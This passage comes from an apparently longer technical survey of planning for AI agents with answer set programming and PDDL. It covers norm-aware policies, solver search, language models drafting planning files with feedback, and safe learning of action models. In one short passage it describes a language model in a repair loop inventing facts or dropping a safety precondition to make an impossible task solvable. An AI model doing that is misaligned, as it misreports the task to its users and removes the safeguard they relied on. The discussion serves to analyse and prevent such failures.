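The solver still returns copy(a), check(a), delete(a), because an answer set can include the outcome in which the check succeeds. Son and colleagues call such a sequence an optimistic plan, one that can reach the goal but is not guaranteed to. Indirect effects can create the same uncertainty without any choice rule, if two laws allow an action to end in different states. This is a risk for an agent, because an answer set looks the same whether its plan is certain to work or works only if the outcomes are favorable.

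The stronger notion is a secure plan, which works however the uncertain outcomes turn out. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2003) uses a planning language called K that supports both notions. For the folder task with fallible checks, no fixed sequence of actions is secure, because the agent has to look at the result of the check before deciding whether to delete.

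### Defaults and missing information

Rules for agents often have exceptions. The following lines require a check by default but exempt temporary folders, and would replace the third precondition in the program:

```
must_check(F) :- folder(F), not exempt(F).
exempt(F)     :- temporary(F).
:- occurs(delete(F),T), must_check(F), not holds(checked(F),T-1).
```

Adding the fact `temporary(b).` withdraws the conclusion that b needs a check, and the general rule stays the same. Another exception takes one more line.

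The choice of default matters for safety. If nobody has recorded whether a folder is temporary, the rules above require a check. But `may_delete(F) :- folder(F), not in_use(F).` would allow the agent to delete every folder whose use nobody has recorded. ASP has a second kind of negation, written `-in_use(F)`, which is true only if the program can derive that the folder is not in use. Ordinary PDDL cannot express this difference, because it treats every fluent missing from the initial state as false. K lets a fluent be true, false or unknown in each state.

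### Norms that an agent should follow

A constraint makes a violation impossible in any plan. Laws, company policies and customs are different, because an agent is able to break them and may sometimes have a reason to. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) in 2008 for such norms. A policy for the folder agent might include:

```
d1: normally ¬permitted(delete(F)) if shared(F)
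d2: normally permitted(delete(F)) if archived(F)
prefer(d1, d2)
```

The word "normally" marks a rule that can have exceptions. Strict rules omit it and override any default they conflict with. Obligations use `obl` and can require the agent to take an action or refrain from it. The translation into ASP determines which rules apply in each state.

For a folder that is both shared and archived, d1 takes precedence and deletion is forbidden. Without the `prefer` line, each default would apply unless the other did, as in the program with p and q, and there would be two answer sets, one permitting the deletion and one forbidding it. Gelfond and Lobo call a policy categorical if every state gives exactly one answer set, so a solver can detect this kind of ambiguity before any agent acts on the policy. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, point out that AOPL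 also allows a policy to forbid and require the same action, because the language does not link prohibitions to obligations.

A categorical policy explicitly permits each action, explicitly forbids it, or does neither. Harders and Inclezan used this classification in 2023 to define three modes of behaviour. A "safe" agent looks for the plan with the largest share of explicitly permitted actions, and a "normal" agent looks for the shortest plan. Neither takes a forbidden action. A "risky" agent looks for the shortest plan and ignores the policy.

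The risky mode turned out to be too crude because, in a small traffic example, it treats three plans of equal length as equally good. One drives on while pedestrians are crossing, another enters a closed street and later drives at 65 miles per hour in a 45 zone, and the last enters the same street but keeps to the limit. Tummala and Inclezan therefore attach penalty points to rules and have the solver minimise the total, which distinguishes the last two plans. The penalty values must be chosen carefully, however. In their illustration, ignoring the pedestrians and entering the closed street carry three points each, and the framework needed a further refinement to prevent harm to people. Ordinary penalties in ASP could produce the same totals, but AOPL also records which rule each plan broke.

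*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) and *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) build on the language.

### Action languages

Time steps and inertia rules make ASP programs tedious to read. Action languages hide them. In the language B, which Gelfond and Lifschitz presented in 1998, copying folder `a` takes three laws:

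```
executable(copy(a), {free})
causes(copy(a), copied(a), {})
causes(copy(a), ¬free, {})
```

The braces hold conditions, and in an effect they may be empty. A law `caused(φ, f)` adds an indirect effect by making f true whenever all conditions in φ are true. Inertia is built in, so facts stay the same unless something changes them. Son and colleagues translate these descriptions into ASP and prove that the answer sets match the courses of events that lead to the goal.

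In the language C+, laws have the form "caused F if G after H", where G concerns the current state and H the previous one. Nothing persists unless a law provides for it, so inertia is written as a law, such as "caused copied(a) if copied(a) after copied(a)". This is not circular because the translation puts a double negation before the "if" part, so the law means that the copy still exists if it existed before and nothing contradicts that. Babb and Lee (2026), in *Cplus2ASP*, describe a translator from the early 2010s that also accepts the language B. Their later language BC+, introduced in 2015, is defined directly through answer sets of logical formulas. Babb and Lee (2025) write in *Action Language BC+* that it combines the best features of its predecessors and gives access to modern ASP constructs such as choice rules.

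A dozen laws are easier for a reviewer to check against a written policy than the program generated from them. The reviewer must then also trust the translator, which is why the correctness theorems matter.

### Grounding and search

A solver like clingo first grounds the program, which turns the rule for the effect of copying into six rules, one for each combination of two folders and three steps. It then searches to determine which of the resulting atoms are true.

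At horizon 3 there are 6 × 3 = 18 possible action occurrences and 7 × 4 = 28 fluent atoms, since seven fluents have a value in each of four states. In the only answer set, three occurrences and seven fluent atoms are true. The solver can find this answer set without guessing. The goal requires `gone(a)` in state 3, and `a` cannot be checked before step 2, so the deletion must happen at step 3, the check at step 2 and the copy at step 1.

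On harder tasks the solver has to guess, and conflict-driven search lets it learn from wrong guesses. Suppose the goal is to delete both folders within six steps, and the solver guesses that the agent copies `a` at step 1. The slot is then permanently full, which contradicts the goal of deleting `b` as well. The solver traces the contradiction to the guess and learns a constraint that forbids copying `a` at step 1. It can rule out steps 2 and 3 in the same way. Step 4 is then the last chance to copy `a` in time, and it also fails. Four conflicts can replace a search through 7⁶ = 117,649 courses of events.

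Long plans are a problem because every step adds a full set of atoms. For example, a task with ten folders and a slot for each has 30 actions and 40 fluents. Copying, checking and deleting every folder one action at a time takes 30 steps, which gives 900 possible action occurrences and 1,240 fluent atoms. Dimopoulos and colleagues allow several actions in one step if they don't interfere. The agent can then copy all ten folders in the first step, check them in the second and delete them in the third. With a horizon of 3, there are only 90 possible occurrences and 160 fluent atoms. The plan is easy to turn back into a sequence because the actions within each step can be put in any order. This method doesn't help with the Towers of Hanoi, where only one disk can move at a time.

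The number of ground versions of an action grows faster with the number of objects when the action involves several of them. For example, an action that moves one of 100 folders from one of 50 servers to another has 100 × 50 × 49 = 245,000 ground versions for every step. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect in a domain where couples go hiking. When they raised the number of couples from five to ten, clingo's average grounding time for a single trip rose from 16.0 to 354.2 seconds, while the search still took under 0.8 seconds.

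*Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (2026) tests three ways to reduce grounding: producing ground rules only when the search needs them, compiling part of the program into specialised code, and rewriting rules so that their grounding is smaller. *Diminution* (2025) also aims to reduce the size of the ground program.

### Finding the right horizon

Usually nobody knows how long the plan will be. A simple method is to try horizons 0, 1, 2 and so on until an answer set appears. Starting again each time would waste work, so clingo lets the programmer divide a program into a part for the start, a part for each new step and a part for the goal. To lengthen the horizon, clingo adds a step and moves the goal to it, keeping the ground rules and learned constraints it already has.

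If the horizon grows by one each time, the first plan found is also the shortest. But the last horizons without a plan are often the hardest, while slightly longer ones are easy because they leave room for detours. Dimopoulos and colleagues give an example in which horizons 0 to 5 take 2, 2, 4, 9, 16 and 13 units of time, and the first plan appears at horizon 5. Trying them in order takes 46 units. Working on five horizons at once finds a plan at horizon 7 after 40 units, and giving longer horizons progressively less time finds one at horizon 8 after 38.

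The difference was larger in their experiments. With a limit of 15 minutes per task, the one-by-one method solved 49 of 120 planning tasks from ASP competitions, and the best mixed strategy solved 66. The mixed strategy's plans were longer, with about 35 states on average instead of slightly more than 20. For an agent, the extra steps may be harmless idling or needless actions on real files, so the program should ask for a plan with as few actions as possible, using the line `#minimize { 1,A,T : occurs(A,T) }.` At horizon 4, this leaves only the four versions of the folder plan with an idle step.

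The same method works with costs, but it finds the lowest-cost plan only among those within the horizon, and a longer plan may cost less. Eiter and colleagues let the task's author choose whether to minimize cost first and then length, or length first and then cost.

### How the speed compares with PDDL planners

Dimopoulos and colleagues compared plasp with Madagascar, a leading planner that translates PDDL tasks into propositional logic. Madagascar then runs a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values satisfying a formula. With 15 minutes and 8 GB per task, Madagascar solved 853 of 1,067 tasks and plasp solved 756. Madagascar did better in 15 of the 37 domains, plasp did better in 7, and they tied in the rest. Much of the gap comes from grounding, for which Madagascar has planning-specific code.

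The best version of plasp also used Fast Downward's first phase, which merges groups of fluents into variables with several values. This step raised the number of tasks solved from 69 to all 76 in a set chosen for tests without it, and from 58 to all 136 in another set chosen for tests with it. Advice on the order of guesses, such as working backwards from the goal, also helped. With one encoding, it raised the number solved from 52 to 68 of 76. Such advice cannot make a wrong plan valid, so, like a planner's heuristic, it can come from an untrusted source.

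Jiang and colleagues compared clingo directly with Fast Downward in three domains, trying to keep the two descriptions as similar as possible.

| Change to the task | clingo | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Longer plans in Blocks World | Slows down steadily | Hardly changes |
| 60 blocks instead of 15 | Slows down less | Slows down a lot |
| A recursive definition in the goal | Slows down slightly | Slows down a lot |
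| More hikers or places | Slows down, mostly in grounding | Slows down about as much |

On the robot task, which needs recursion to work out which rooms are accessible, clingo was much faster when the robot had fewer than eight rooms to visit. Some of Fast Downward's slowdown may come from its configuration, which had to be changed for the recursive tasks because the optimal planners did not accept derived facts. The study is from 2018 and used planner settings from 2011. Its trends will probably hold up better than its exact running times, since they match how the two methods work. Clingo grounds every step in advance, while Fast Downward builds states as it goes.

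SAT planning is a close relative of ASP planning. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (2026) presents a SAT planner that grounds a task only in part. This planner and another SAT planner complemented planners that search through states, with better results in five domains, including Blocks World. The paper suggests combining the two kinds.

### Criteria for choosing

A PDDL planner normally returns one plan, while clingo can list every plan up to a given length. For someone who wants to know what a planning model permits, this difference often matters more than speed. In the version of the folder task with a slot for each folder, adding `:- not holds(gone(b),n).` and setting n = 6 would immediately produce the plan that deletes b for no reason.

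| If the task has | Start with |
|---|---|
| Long plans made of simple actions | PDDL |
| A need for the lowest cost, with no known limit on length | PDDL, with an admissible heuristic |
| Indirect effects or recursive definitions | ASP |
| Defaults, exceptions or norms that may conflict | ASP, perhaps through an action language or AOPL |
| Facts that may be unknown | ASP |
| A reviewer who wants to see all short plans | ASP |
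| Actions that each involve many objects | A planner that avoids full grounding |

Writing a task in basic PDDL doesn't rule out answer set programming, because plasp can translate the same files for clingo. Plasp accepts conditional effects and quantifiers, but not numbers, action costs, durations, preferences or constraints on the states a plan passes through. Running both a PDDL planner and clingo on the same files guards against bugs in either system, but not against mistakes in the files.

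## Having a language model write the PDDL or ASP

Few people can write a PDDL domain or an ASP program, and even experts make mistakes in them. A language model can do much of the work by translating an English request into PDDL or ASP, and a planner or solver then finds a plan. Fast Downward's plans are valid for the PDDL files it receives, so the language model can make a plan wrong only by misdescribing the task in those files.

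This approach goes back to LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023. In LLM+P, a language model wrote a PDDL problem file, Fast Downward found a plan, and the language model translated the plan back into English.

Leaving the search to other software made sense. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on the tasks a solver performs. They did fairly well at deciding whether a fact follows from a program and whether a given set is an answer set, but struggled to compute an answer set. Language models have improved since then, but clingo has the further advantage that its search is exhaustive, so it can establish that no plan exists within the horizon.

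### How much to leave to the language model

People can write part of the planning model themselves. For the folder agent, they could divide the work with the language model in three obvious ways, and each allows a mistake that no planner would detect.

| The language model writes | Supplied in advance | Possible unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | Domain file, objects, initial state | `(gone b)` instead of `(gone a)` |
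| The problem file | Domain file | `(checked a)` in the initial state |
| Both files | Only the request | `delete` has no precondition |

With the wrong goal, the agent deletes the wrong folder but still checks a copy first. The mistake in the initial state is worse because the agent skips that check. The precondition of `delete` is intact, but the file lists the check as already done, so the planner returns the one-step plan `delete(a)`. It's therefore safer to have an ordinary program read the initial state from the disk and have the language model write only the goal. If the language model writes both the domain file and the problem file, the safety rule itself depends on the translation.

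LLM+P belongs in the middle row. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDDLCoder* that LLM+P needed a finished domain file and a matching example in the prompt. Later systems left more to the language model. In 2023, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write domain files, but PDDL experts had to correct many errors, according to *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025). NL2Plan, from 2024, produces both the domain file and the problem file from a short description.

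ASP has no separate domain file, but people can still write the rules for actions and let the language model add only the goal constraint.

### Repairing a draft from error messages

Early systems often used the language model's first draft. For ASP this worked badly. Szeider (2026), in *ASP-Bench*, cites a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems. Most recent systems instead run the draft, show the language model any error messages and ask for a correction. How much this helps depends on the mistake:

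| Mistake in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| `(copyed ?f)` instead of `(copied ?f)` | The parser reports an undeclared predicate |
| `(free)` missing from the initial state | The planner reports that no plan exists |
| `delete` has no precondition | The planner returns delete(a), with no error message |

A parser message usually points to a line, but "no plan exists" could have many causes. PDDLCoder therefore also passes on some of Fast Downward's statistics, such as how many facts and actions are reachable. If `(free)` is missing, no action is reachable, which narrows down the cause.

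The planner may also be correct when it reports that no plan exists. For example, with a single backup slot, no plan can delete both folders. If the loop continues until the planner finds a plan, the language model may make the task solvable by inventing a second slot or dropping the precondition. PDDLCoder's prompt tells the language model to make sure the task is solvable. That makes sense on a benchmark where every task has a solution, but an agent working on real files should be able to tell its user that a request is impossible. Locking the domain file prevents the language model from removing the precondition, though it could still add false facts to the initial state.

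Laule and colleagues print a complete PDDLCoder run in which neither the parser nor the planner reported the important error. The task has five pegs, and a robot arm has to move each of four coloured rings to a peg of the same colour.

1. The language model writes both files, and the parser of the plan validator VAL accepts them.
2. Fast Downward finds an 11-step plan. The arm puts the yellow ring on the yellow peg, on top of the green ring, and then takes the green ring out from underneath.
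3. A second language model acts as a critic. It sees the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL files. It objects that the arm would pick up the top ring, which is the yellow one.
4. The first language model adds a fluent `peg_empty` and makes it a precondition for placing a ring.
5. Fast Downward finds a 15-step plan. The critic accepts it, and it later works in a simulator.

The critic was right in this case, but it is a language model, so its judgments aren't guaranteed to be correct. The repair is also too strict, because it rules out stacking, which the description doesn't forbid. Suppose there are five pegs, each holding one ring of the wrong colour. In the repaired domain, the arm can only return a ring to the peg it came from, so the planner would report that no plan exists. A real arm could solve the task by temporarily stacking one ring on another.

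### What counts as success

Published success rates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Take a folder domain in which `delete` has no precondition:

| Definition of success | Verdict on the faulty domain |
|---|---|
| The files parse | Success |
| The planner finds a plan | Success |
| The plan works in a simulator that enforces the rule | Failure |
| A reference checker accepts the answer | Failure, if the checker tests the rule |

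Some studies use another language model to judge whether the generated code is correct, but that model may wrongly accept or reject it. Planetarium, a benchmark covered in a later section, directly compares the meaning of problem files.

### PDDL with part of the description given

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplied the domain file and had the language model write the problem file. Their benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, covers 13 domains with up to 40 objects per task. It contains about 460,000 English descriptions, each paired with a problem file that Fast Downward can solve. They fine-tuned small language models on such pairs. They also used the planner to build data for training a language model to prefer a correct file to a damaged one. During testing, the language model could revise each draft up to five times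 in response to parser and planner messages.

Success here means the share of files that parse for which the planner finds a plan. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning raised this share from 9.7% to 80.1%, and adding feedback raised it to 80.7%. If files that don't parse count as failures, the result is about 69% of all tasks with or without feedback. Feedback helped DeepSeek-R1-7B more, raising the same measure from 48% to 53%, but training still mattered far more than repair for both of these small language models.

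In a typical repair, the language model had left out a connection between two places in a delivery task. The file parsed, but the truck couldn't move, and the planner's feedback led the language model to add the connection. This repair is good only if the English description mentions the connection, because otherwise the language model has made up a road. The descriptions in NL-PDDL-Bench come from templates that state the objects, initial facts and goals, so the task is closer to transcription than to working out what a person wants.

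Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, reverse the roles. The problem files already exist, and the language model writes the domain. The feedback draws on a correct reference domain that the language model never sees:

- A plan message shows a known good plan that VAL rejects under the draft domain. If the draft wrongly required a free slot for `check`, the plan copy(a), check(a), delete(a) would fail at its second step.
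- A landmark message lists actions of which every correct plan must contain at least one, together with a plan for the draft domain that contains none of them. If `delete` had no precondition, the planner would return delete(a), and the message would say that check(a) is missing.

Landmark messages can therefore reveal the missing precondition, which ordinary planner messages don't. They also work without a complete reference domain. Someone who knows no PDDL can still say that every plan for deleting `a` must include a check of `a`.

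The program usually has several messages to choose from. In the simplest version, it picks one at random. In another, it tries several, keeps the resulting drafts in a tree, and chooses which to develop further mainly by how few of the known good plans fail with each one.

To score a draft, Oswald and colleagues take a set P of plans for the reference domain and a set P′ of plans for the draft domain:

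score = ½ × (share of P valid in the draft + share of P′ valid in the reference)

A draft that is too strict lowers the first share, and one that is too loose lowers the second. Suppose we take one shortest plan from each version of the folder domain. The correct domain's plan is also valid in the faulty domain, which lacks the precondition, so the first share is 1. The faulty domain's plan, delete(a), is invalid in the reference, so the second share is 0. The faulty domain therefore scores 50%, even though it is dangerous.

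The results are modest. gpt-5-mini averaged 54% without feedback and between 64% and 72% with it. Searching through messages added one to four points over picking them at random. Of 160 runs, 17 reached a perfect score without feedback, and at most 35 did with any kind of feedback. With search and both kinds of message, gpt-5-mini produced at least one perfect draft in each of the eight domains, but a user without the reference domain would have no sure way to tell which draft that was.

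### PDDL written from scratch

In PDDLCoder, a language model writes both the domain file and the problem file. It receives an English description and the names and essential parameters of the actions, but not their preconditions or effects. It can edit a file, run the planner or consult the critic in any order, for up to 50 steps. The result counts as a success if the plan works in a simulator built from a correct domain. Because the language model chooses its own parameters for the actions, another language model first translates the plan into the simulator's format.

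Using the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 95 of 106 tasks (89.6%), while an adapted version of NL2Plan solved 45.3% with the same model on the same tasks. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but this gap is large.

The scores depend heavily on whether success means finding a plan or finding one that works in the simulator. In nine of DeepSeek's 11 failures, the planner found a plan that didn't work in the simulator. In the other two, it found no plan. With the smaller Gemma 4 31b, the planner found 96 plans, of which 31 didn't work. If the study had counted every plan found as a success, Gemma would have scored 91% instead of 61%. The translation into the simulator's format may have caused a few of these failures, since it spoiled about 2% of correct plans in a separate test.

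Removing the critic reduced DeepSeek's total from 95 to 73, and its success rate on the ring tasks fell from 93% to 40%. When PDDLCoder used all its tools in a fixed order, it solved 60 tasks. The two versions had different budgets, but letting the language model respond to the problem it has just found seems to help.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, divide the repairs among specialised agents, each a language model with its own prompt. An orchestrator, also a language model, turns the request into a structured list of goals and constraints and then into PDDL. It then reads the messages from the planner and validator and chooses an agent to revise the files, repeating this up to four times. The hardcoded agents have fixed jobs, such as correcting syntax or looking for constraints missing from the files. The orchestrator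 can also write a new prompt for a "dynamic" agent to suit the problem. Without the dynamic agent, success rates hardly changed, but the system needed more rounds.

| Language model | Tasks | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | PlanBench, four sets | 7–49% | 90–100% |
| Gemini-3-flash | PlanBench, four sets | 97–99% | 97–99% |
| GPT-5.4 | Meeting planning | 85% | 81% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Hard Sokoban tasks | 78% | 20% |

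PlanBench consists of classical planning tasks such as logistics and stacking blocks. In the first three rows, a plan counts as a success if GPT-5-mini judged that it agreed with a reference plan. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points, so the difference in meeting planning may be noise. The large gain for GPT-5.4 and the lack of one for Gemini-3-flash are both clearly real.

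When a language model can already solve the tasks alone, writing PDDL can raise its success rate only a little and can lower it a lot, as it did in Sokoban. The reason to use PDDL is then that a person can read and correct the safety rule before the search, and a validator can check every plan against it afterward.

### Writing ASP

Ishay and Lee's LLM+AL uses BC+, the action language introduced in the previous section. The language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, first declares the fluents and actions, then lists the relevant facts about the domain in English and turns them into BC+ laws. It then revises the program using messages from the reasoner Cplus2ASP.

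One of their examples is the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river in a boat for two. Cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank or in the boat. The language model's first draft declared the number of people on a bank as an ordinary fluent, but its laws added to and subtracted from that number. Cplus2ASP rejected this with the message that such a law needs an "additive constant", and the model corrected the declaration. The model then wrote five test queries and noted whether each should have a solution. For instance, a missionary and a cannibal should be able to cross together, but a missionary should not be able to cross alone, because that would leave two missionaries with three cannibals. All five tests gave the expected result, and the reasoner found a plan with 11 crossings, the minimum.

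Queries that should have no solution are very useful tests because they can expose missing preconditions. For the folder agent, a query that deletes `a` without a check should have no solution, and if it has one, the precondition is missing. In LLM+AL, the same language model writes the program and the expected test results, so a single misunderstanding can affect both. A person who writes even two or three of these queries provides an independent check.

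Across 30 puzzles, repair increased the number of programs that ran from 7 to 26 and the number that gave correct answers from 5 to 15, leaving 11 that ran but didn't give a correct answer. Ishay and Lee examined the final programs by hand and found 42 errors. Twelve were missing rules, and five were rules with no basis in the puzzle, such as one that barred the only two people who can row from sharing the boat. The puzzles that LLM+AL had failed needed an average of about two or three manual corrections each.

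Three of the river puzzles have no solution. LLM+AL correctly found no plan up to a fixed length for two of them, and did so for the third after two manual corrections. Without the reasoner, o1-preview correctly labelled all three unsolvable, but it also gave that label to five puzzles that have solutions.

In the later system described in *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), the language model writes ASP directly, following the same general instructions for every kind of task. In tests on six benchmarks, using solver messages to repair the program contributed most to the system's performance. On tasks involving defaults and exceptions, the system clearly outperformed those that translate into a logic without defaults. A short guide to ASP also worked much better than long documentation, apparently because too much text makes a language model less likely to follow the rules. Including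 a whole clingo manual in the prompt is therefore probably a bad idea.

*ALM–ASP* (Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference on knowledge representation) divides writing and reviewing between two agents. The Modeler edits the program and runs clingo, and the Validator compares the program with the original request. The Validator is a language model, not a program like VAL. It can read and run the program but not change it, and it starts each review with no memory of earlier ones, so the Modeler's previous reasoning can't influence it.

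They illustrate the process with the task of colouring the nodes of a graph so that connected nodes differ. Suppose the Modeler's draft contains this rule:

```
{ color(N,C) : col(C) } <= 1 :- node(N).
```

Clingo reports that no rule defines `col`, and the Modeler adds a list of colours. The program now has answer sets, so clingo reports no further problems. But the rule allows at most one colour per node, so a node can have none. The Validator detects this, and the Modeler replaces `<= 1` with `= 1`.

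On difficult problems from an existing benchmark and three programming contests, ALM–ASP produced valid programs and correct results more often than general-purpose language models alone. It also solved more instances than CP-Agent, an earlier system by Szeider. Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues say that the Validator's approval doesn't guarantee a correct program.

The best result so far comes from Szeider's own benchmark, ASP-Bench, which has 64 problems, each in an easy and a hard version. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and ran Python code that called clingo, and chose when to revise its programs. It solved every easy problem in each of two runs and every hard problem in each of three. An answer counted as correct if a checker written for that problem accepted it and, for optimisation problems, it matched the known optimum. The agent had no access to the checkers.

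On the hard problems, the agent ran code 7.7 times on average. One of these problems is a version of the Towers of Hanoi with four pegs, in which every disk must visit both middle pegs. In one run, the agent had a correct program after six executions. In another, which needed 20 executions, clingo took too long, so the agent tested its rules on one to three disks, confirmed that they were right and then made the program more efficient.

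A perfect score doesn't mean that writing ASP from English is solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped create the benchmark, so it may find the wording unusually easy to interpret. Szeider improved the agent's instructions by studying its failures on a few of the easy problems. The checkers test only a program's answers, so a faulty program can pass, as the folder program without its inertia rule would at horizon 3. This matters little if someone needs a single answer, but an agent that uses the same rules every day needs a program that stays correct when the folders change.

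## Learning actions and symbols from data

We can learn actions from records of past runs instead of having a language model write them. If a log holds the state of the disk before and after every action that people or scripts took on it, a learning algorithm can compare these states to infer what each action requires and changes. Someone still has to supply the vocabulary for describing states and actions. According to *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026), almost all symbolic methods assume that the observations show every predicate and every argument of each action.

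A learned planning model can fit the log and still be wrong. A successful run contains only actions that worked, so a model with the right effects but no preconditions fits every such run. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) use this example in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* to explain why earlier methods could produce plans that fail.

### Keeping every precondition that no run has contradicted

Safe action model learning (SAM) is more cautious. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, proposed it for actions without parameters, and Juba and colleagues extended it to action schemas. SAM begins by treating every possible fact as a precondition of every action, including both a fluent and its opposite, and gives the actions no effects. It then goes through the log and applies two rules:

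- If a fact was not true before the action, remove it from the action's preconditions.
- If a fact was not true before the action but was true afterwards, add it to the action's effects.

The remaining preconditions are the facts that were true every time the action occurred. A single run of copy(a), check(a), delete(a) gives the following result, where ¬ marks a false fluent.

| Action | Learned preconditions | Learned effects |
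|---|---|---|
| copy(f) | free, ¬copied(f), ¬checked(f), ¬gone(f) | copied(f), ¬free |
| check(f) | ¬free, copied(f), ¬checked(f), ¬gone(f) | checked(f) |
| delete(f) | ¬free, copied(f), checked(f), ¬gone(f) | gone(f) |

The effects are all correct. Each action has its true precondition and three superfluous ones. Because the schemas contain a variable, a planner can also use them to delete b, which nobody touched in the recorded run.

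### Why the learned plans are valid

SAM guarantees that any plan valid in the learned planning model is also valid in the true model, which is the unknown description that matches how the disk behaves. The proof covers preconditions and effects separately.

SAM removes a precondition only after the action has worked without it, so it never removes a true one. If the learned preconditions hold, the true ones hold too.

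SAM adds an effect only after observing the change, so every learned effect is real, but it can miss some effects. Suppose that `check` also locks the slot, making free false. In the recorded run the slot was already full, so free was already false and did not change. Because ¬free was true before every recorded `check`, SAM kept it as a precondition. A learned plan can therefore use `check` only when the slot is full, where the missing effect makes no difference, so the predicted state matches the true state after every step.

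The proof assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state and that the log records every fluent without errors. It also assumes that preconditions are plain lists of facts, that effects don't depend on conditions, and that each parameter of an action stands for a different object. Without the last assumption, if the log contains only sync(a, a), after which `a` is up to date, SAM can't determine whether sync(f, g) updates the first folder, the second or both. An extended version, E-SAM, splits such an action into variants that apply only where the result is certain, but the number of variants can grow exponentially.

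### Missed plans and the number of runs

This caution makes the planner miss some valid plans. Suppose someone has moved the checked copy of `a` to an archive, so the slot is free again. The agent can now delete `a` immediately, but the learned `delete` requires a full slot. The planner would therefore copy `b` to fill the slot and then delete `a`. If there were no other folder to copy, it would find no plan. A single recorded deletion with a free slot would remove the unnecessary precondition.

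In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023), Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues found similar cases in benchmark domains. After 80 runs, the learned model still required a planetary rover to be equipped for soil analysis before it could report on rocks. In a domain based on the game Minecraft, the goal was to have a pogo stick, and every recorded action took place before the agent had one. SAM therefore made not having a pogo stick a precondition of every action.

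Juba and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to make missed plans rare:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

Here ε is the acceptable share of solvable tasks for which the learned planning model has no plan, and δ is the acceptable risk of drawing a log that leads to a higher share. K is the number of ways to match the parameters of each predicate to those of each action. The folder domain has four predicates and three actions, with one way to match each pair, so K is 12. With ε and δ both at 5%, 588 runs are enough.

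The bound comes from counting the possible planning models. Each of the 12 pairs can appear in the preconditions as true, as false or not at all, and the same goes for the effects, which gives 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, models. A model that fails on more than 5% of tasks has at most a 0.95⁵⁸⁸ chance of agreeing with all 588 random runs. Multiplying that by 282 billion shows that the chance of any such model agreeing with all the runs is below 5%.

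The number of folders does not appear in the formula. Stern and Juba's original bound, which treats copy(a) and copy(b) as unrelated actions, requires about 2,480 runs for two folders and 34,300 for ten folders with one slot. In experiments, SAM needed far fewer runs than either bound requires. It recovered the true planning model from a single run in 11 of 12 competition domains, and from two runs in the other. Those runs were more varied than ours, in which the same three actions always occur in the same order.

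Validity does not depend on the number of runs, but the 5% limit on missed plans holds only if future tasks resemble the recorded ones. The limit is also easy to misread as the share of "no plan" reports that are wrong. If nine in ten tasks have a solution and the planner misses 5% of those, 31% of its "no plan" reports are wrong by Stern and Juba's formula, because impossible tasks are rare.

### What is possible and what is permitted

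In our log, the agent deleted a folder only after checking its copy, so SAM learned the safety rule. If we add one run in which someone copies `a` and deletes it without a check, SAM loses the rule. Because `checked(a)` was false before a successful deletion, SAM removes it from the preconditions of `delete`, and no later run can restore it.

SAM's guarantee concerns what the disk allows, and the disk allowed the deletion, so this isn't a mistake by SAM's own standard. A log of successful actions shows which actions are possible but doesn't show which are forbidden. Even before the bad run, SAM had kept checked(f) only because no run had contradicted it, which is also why it kept ¬free. People should therefore add safety rules by hand after the learning, as preconditions or constraints. The guarantee still holds, because an extra precondition can only remove plans.

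Failed actions can reveal things that successful ones can't. Suppose the disk itself refuses to delete `a` when there is a copy but no check. Of the four learned preconditions of `delete`, only checked(a) was false then, so it must be a true precondition. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, use such failures to learn an optimistic planning model alongside the cautious one. The optimistic model keeps only the preconditions that the failures require and allows for every effect that the log has not ruled out. Its plans may fail, but if it has no plan, the true planning model has none either. With enough examples, both learned models converge on the true one. For the folder agent, the failed attempts should take place on a test disk.

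### Numbers, hidden facts and noise

Suppose that copying a folder requires enough free disk space. Three recorded copies involved folders of 2, 4 and 1 GB, with 10, 6 and 3 GB free. The algorithm N-SAM, also by Mordoch and colleagues, treats these as points in a plane and allows copying anywhere inside the triangle they form. If the true precondition is a set of linear inequalities, the states that satisfy it form a convex region, so every point in the triangle satisfies it too. N-SAM would allow copying a 2 GB folder with 6 GB free, but not a 1 GB folder with 50 GB free, because that point lies outside the triangle.

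With n numbers, N-SAM needs at least n + 1 suitably different observations of an action before it allows that action. The 2025 revision of the paper presents N-SAM*, which can use an action after a single observation, though at first only with exactly the same numbers. Mordoch and colleagues show that no safe algorithm can guarantee that it will solve most tasks when the rules include an inequality between two changing quantities, such as "folder size is at most free space".

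Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* that failed attempts add nothing to the safe numeric preconditions. Their system, NOAM, instead uses failed attempts to build an optimistic planning model, which it tries when the safe model yields no plan. After fewer than 100 practice tasks, NOAM could solve most test problems in all nine domains.

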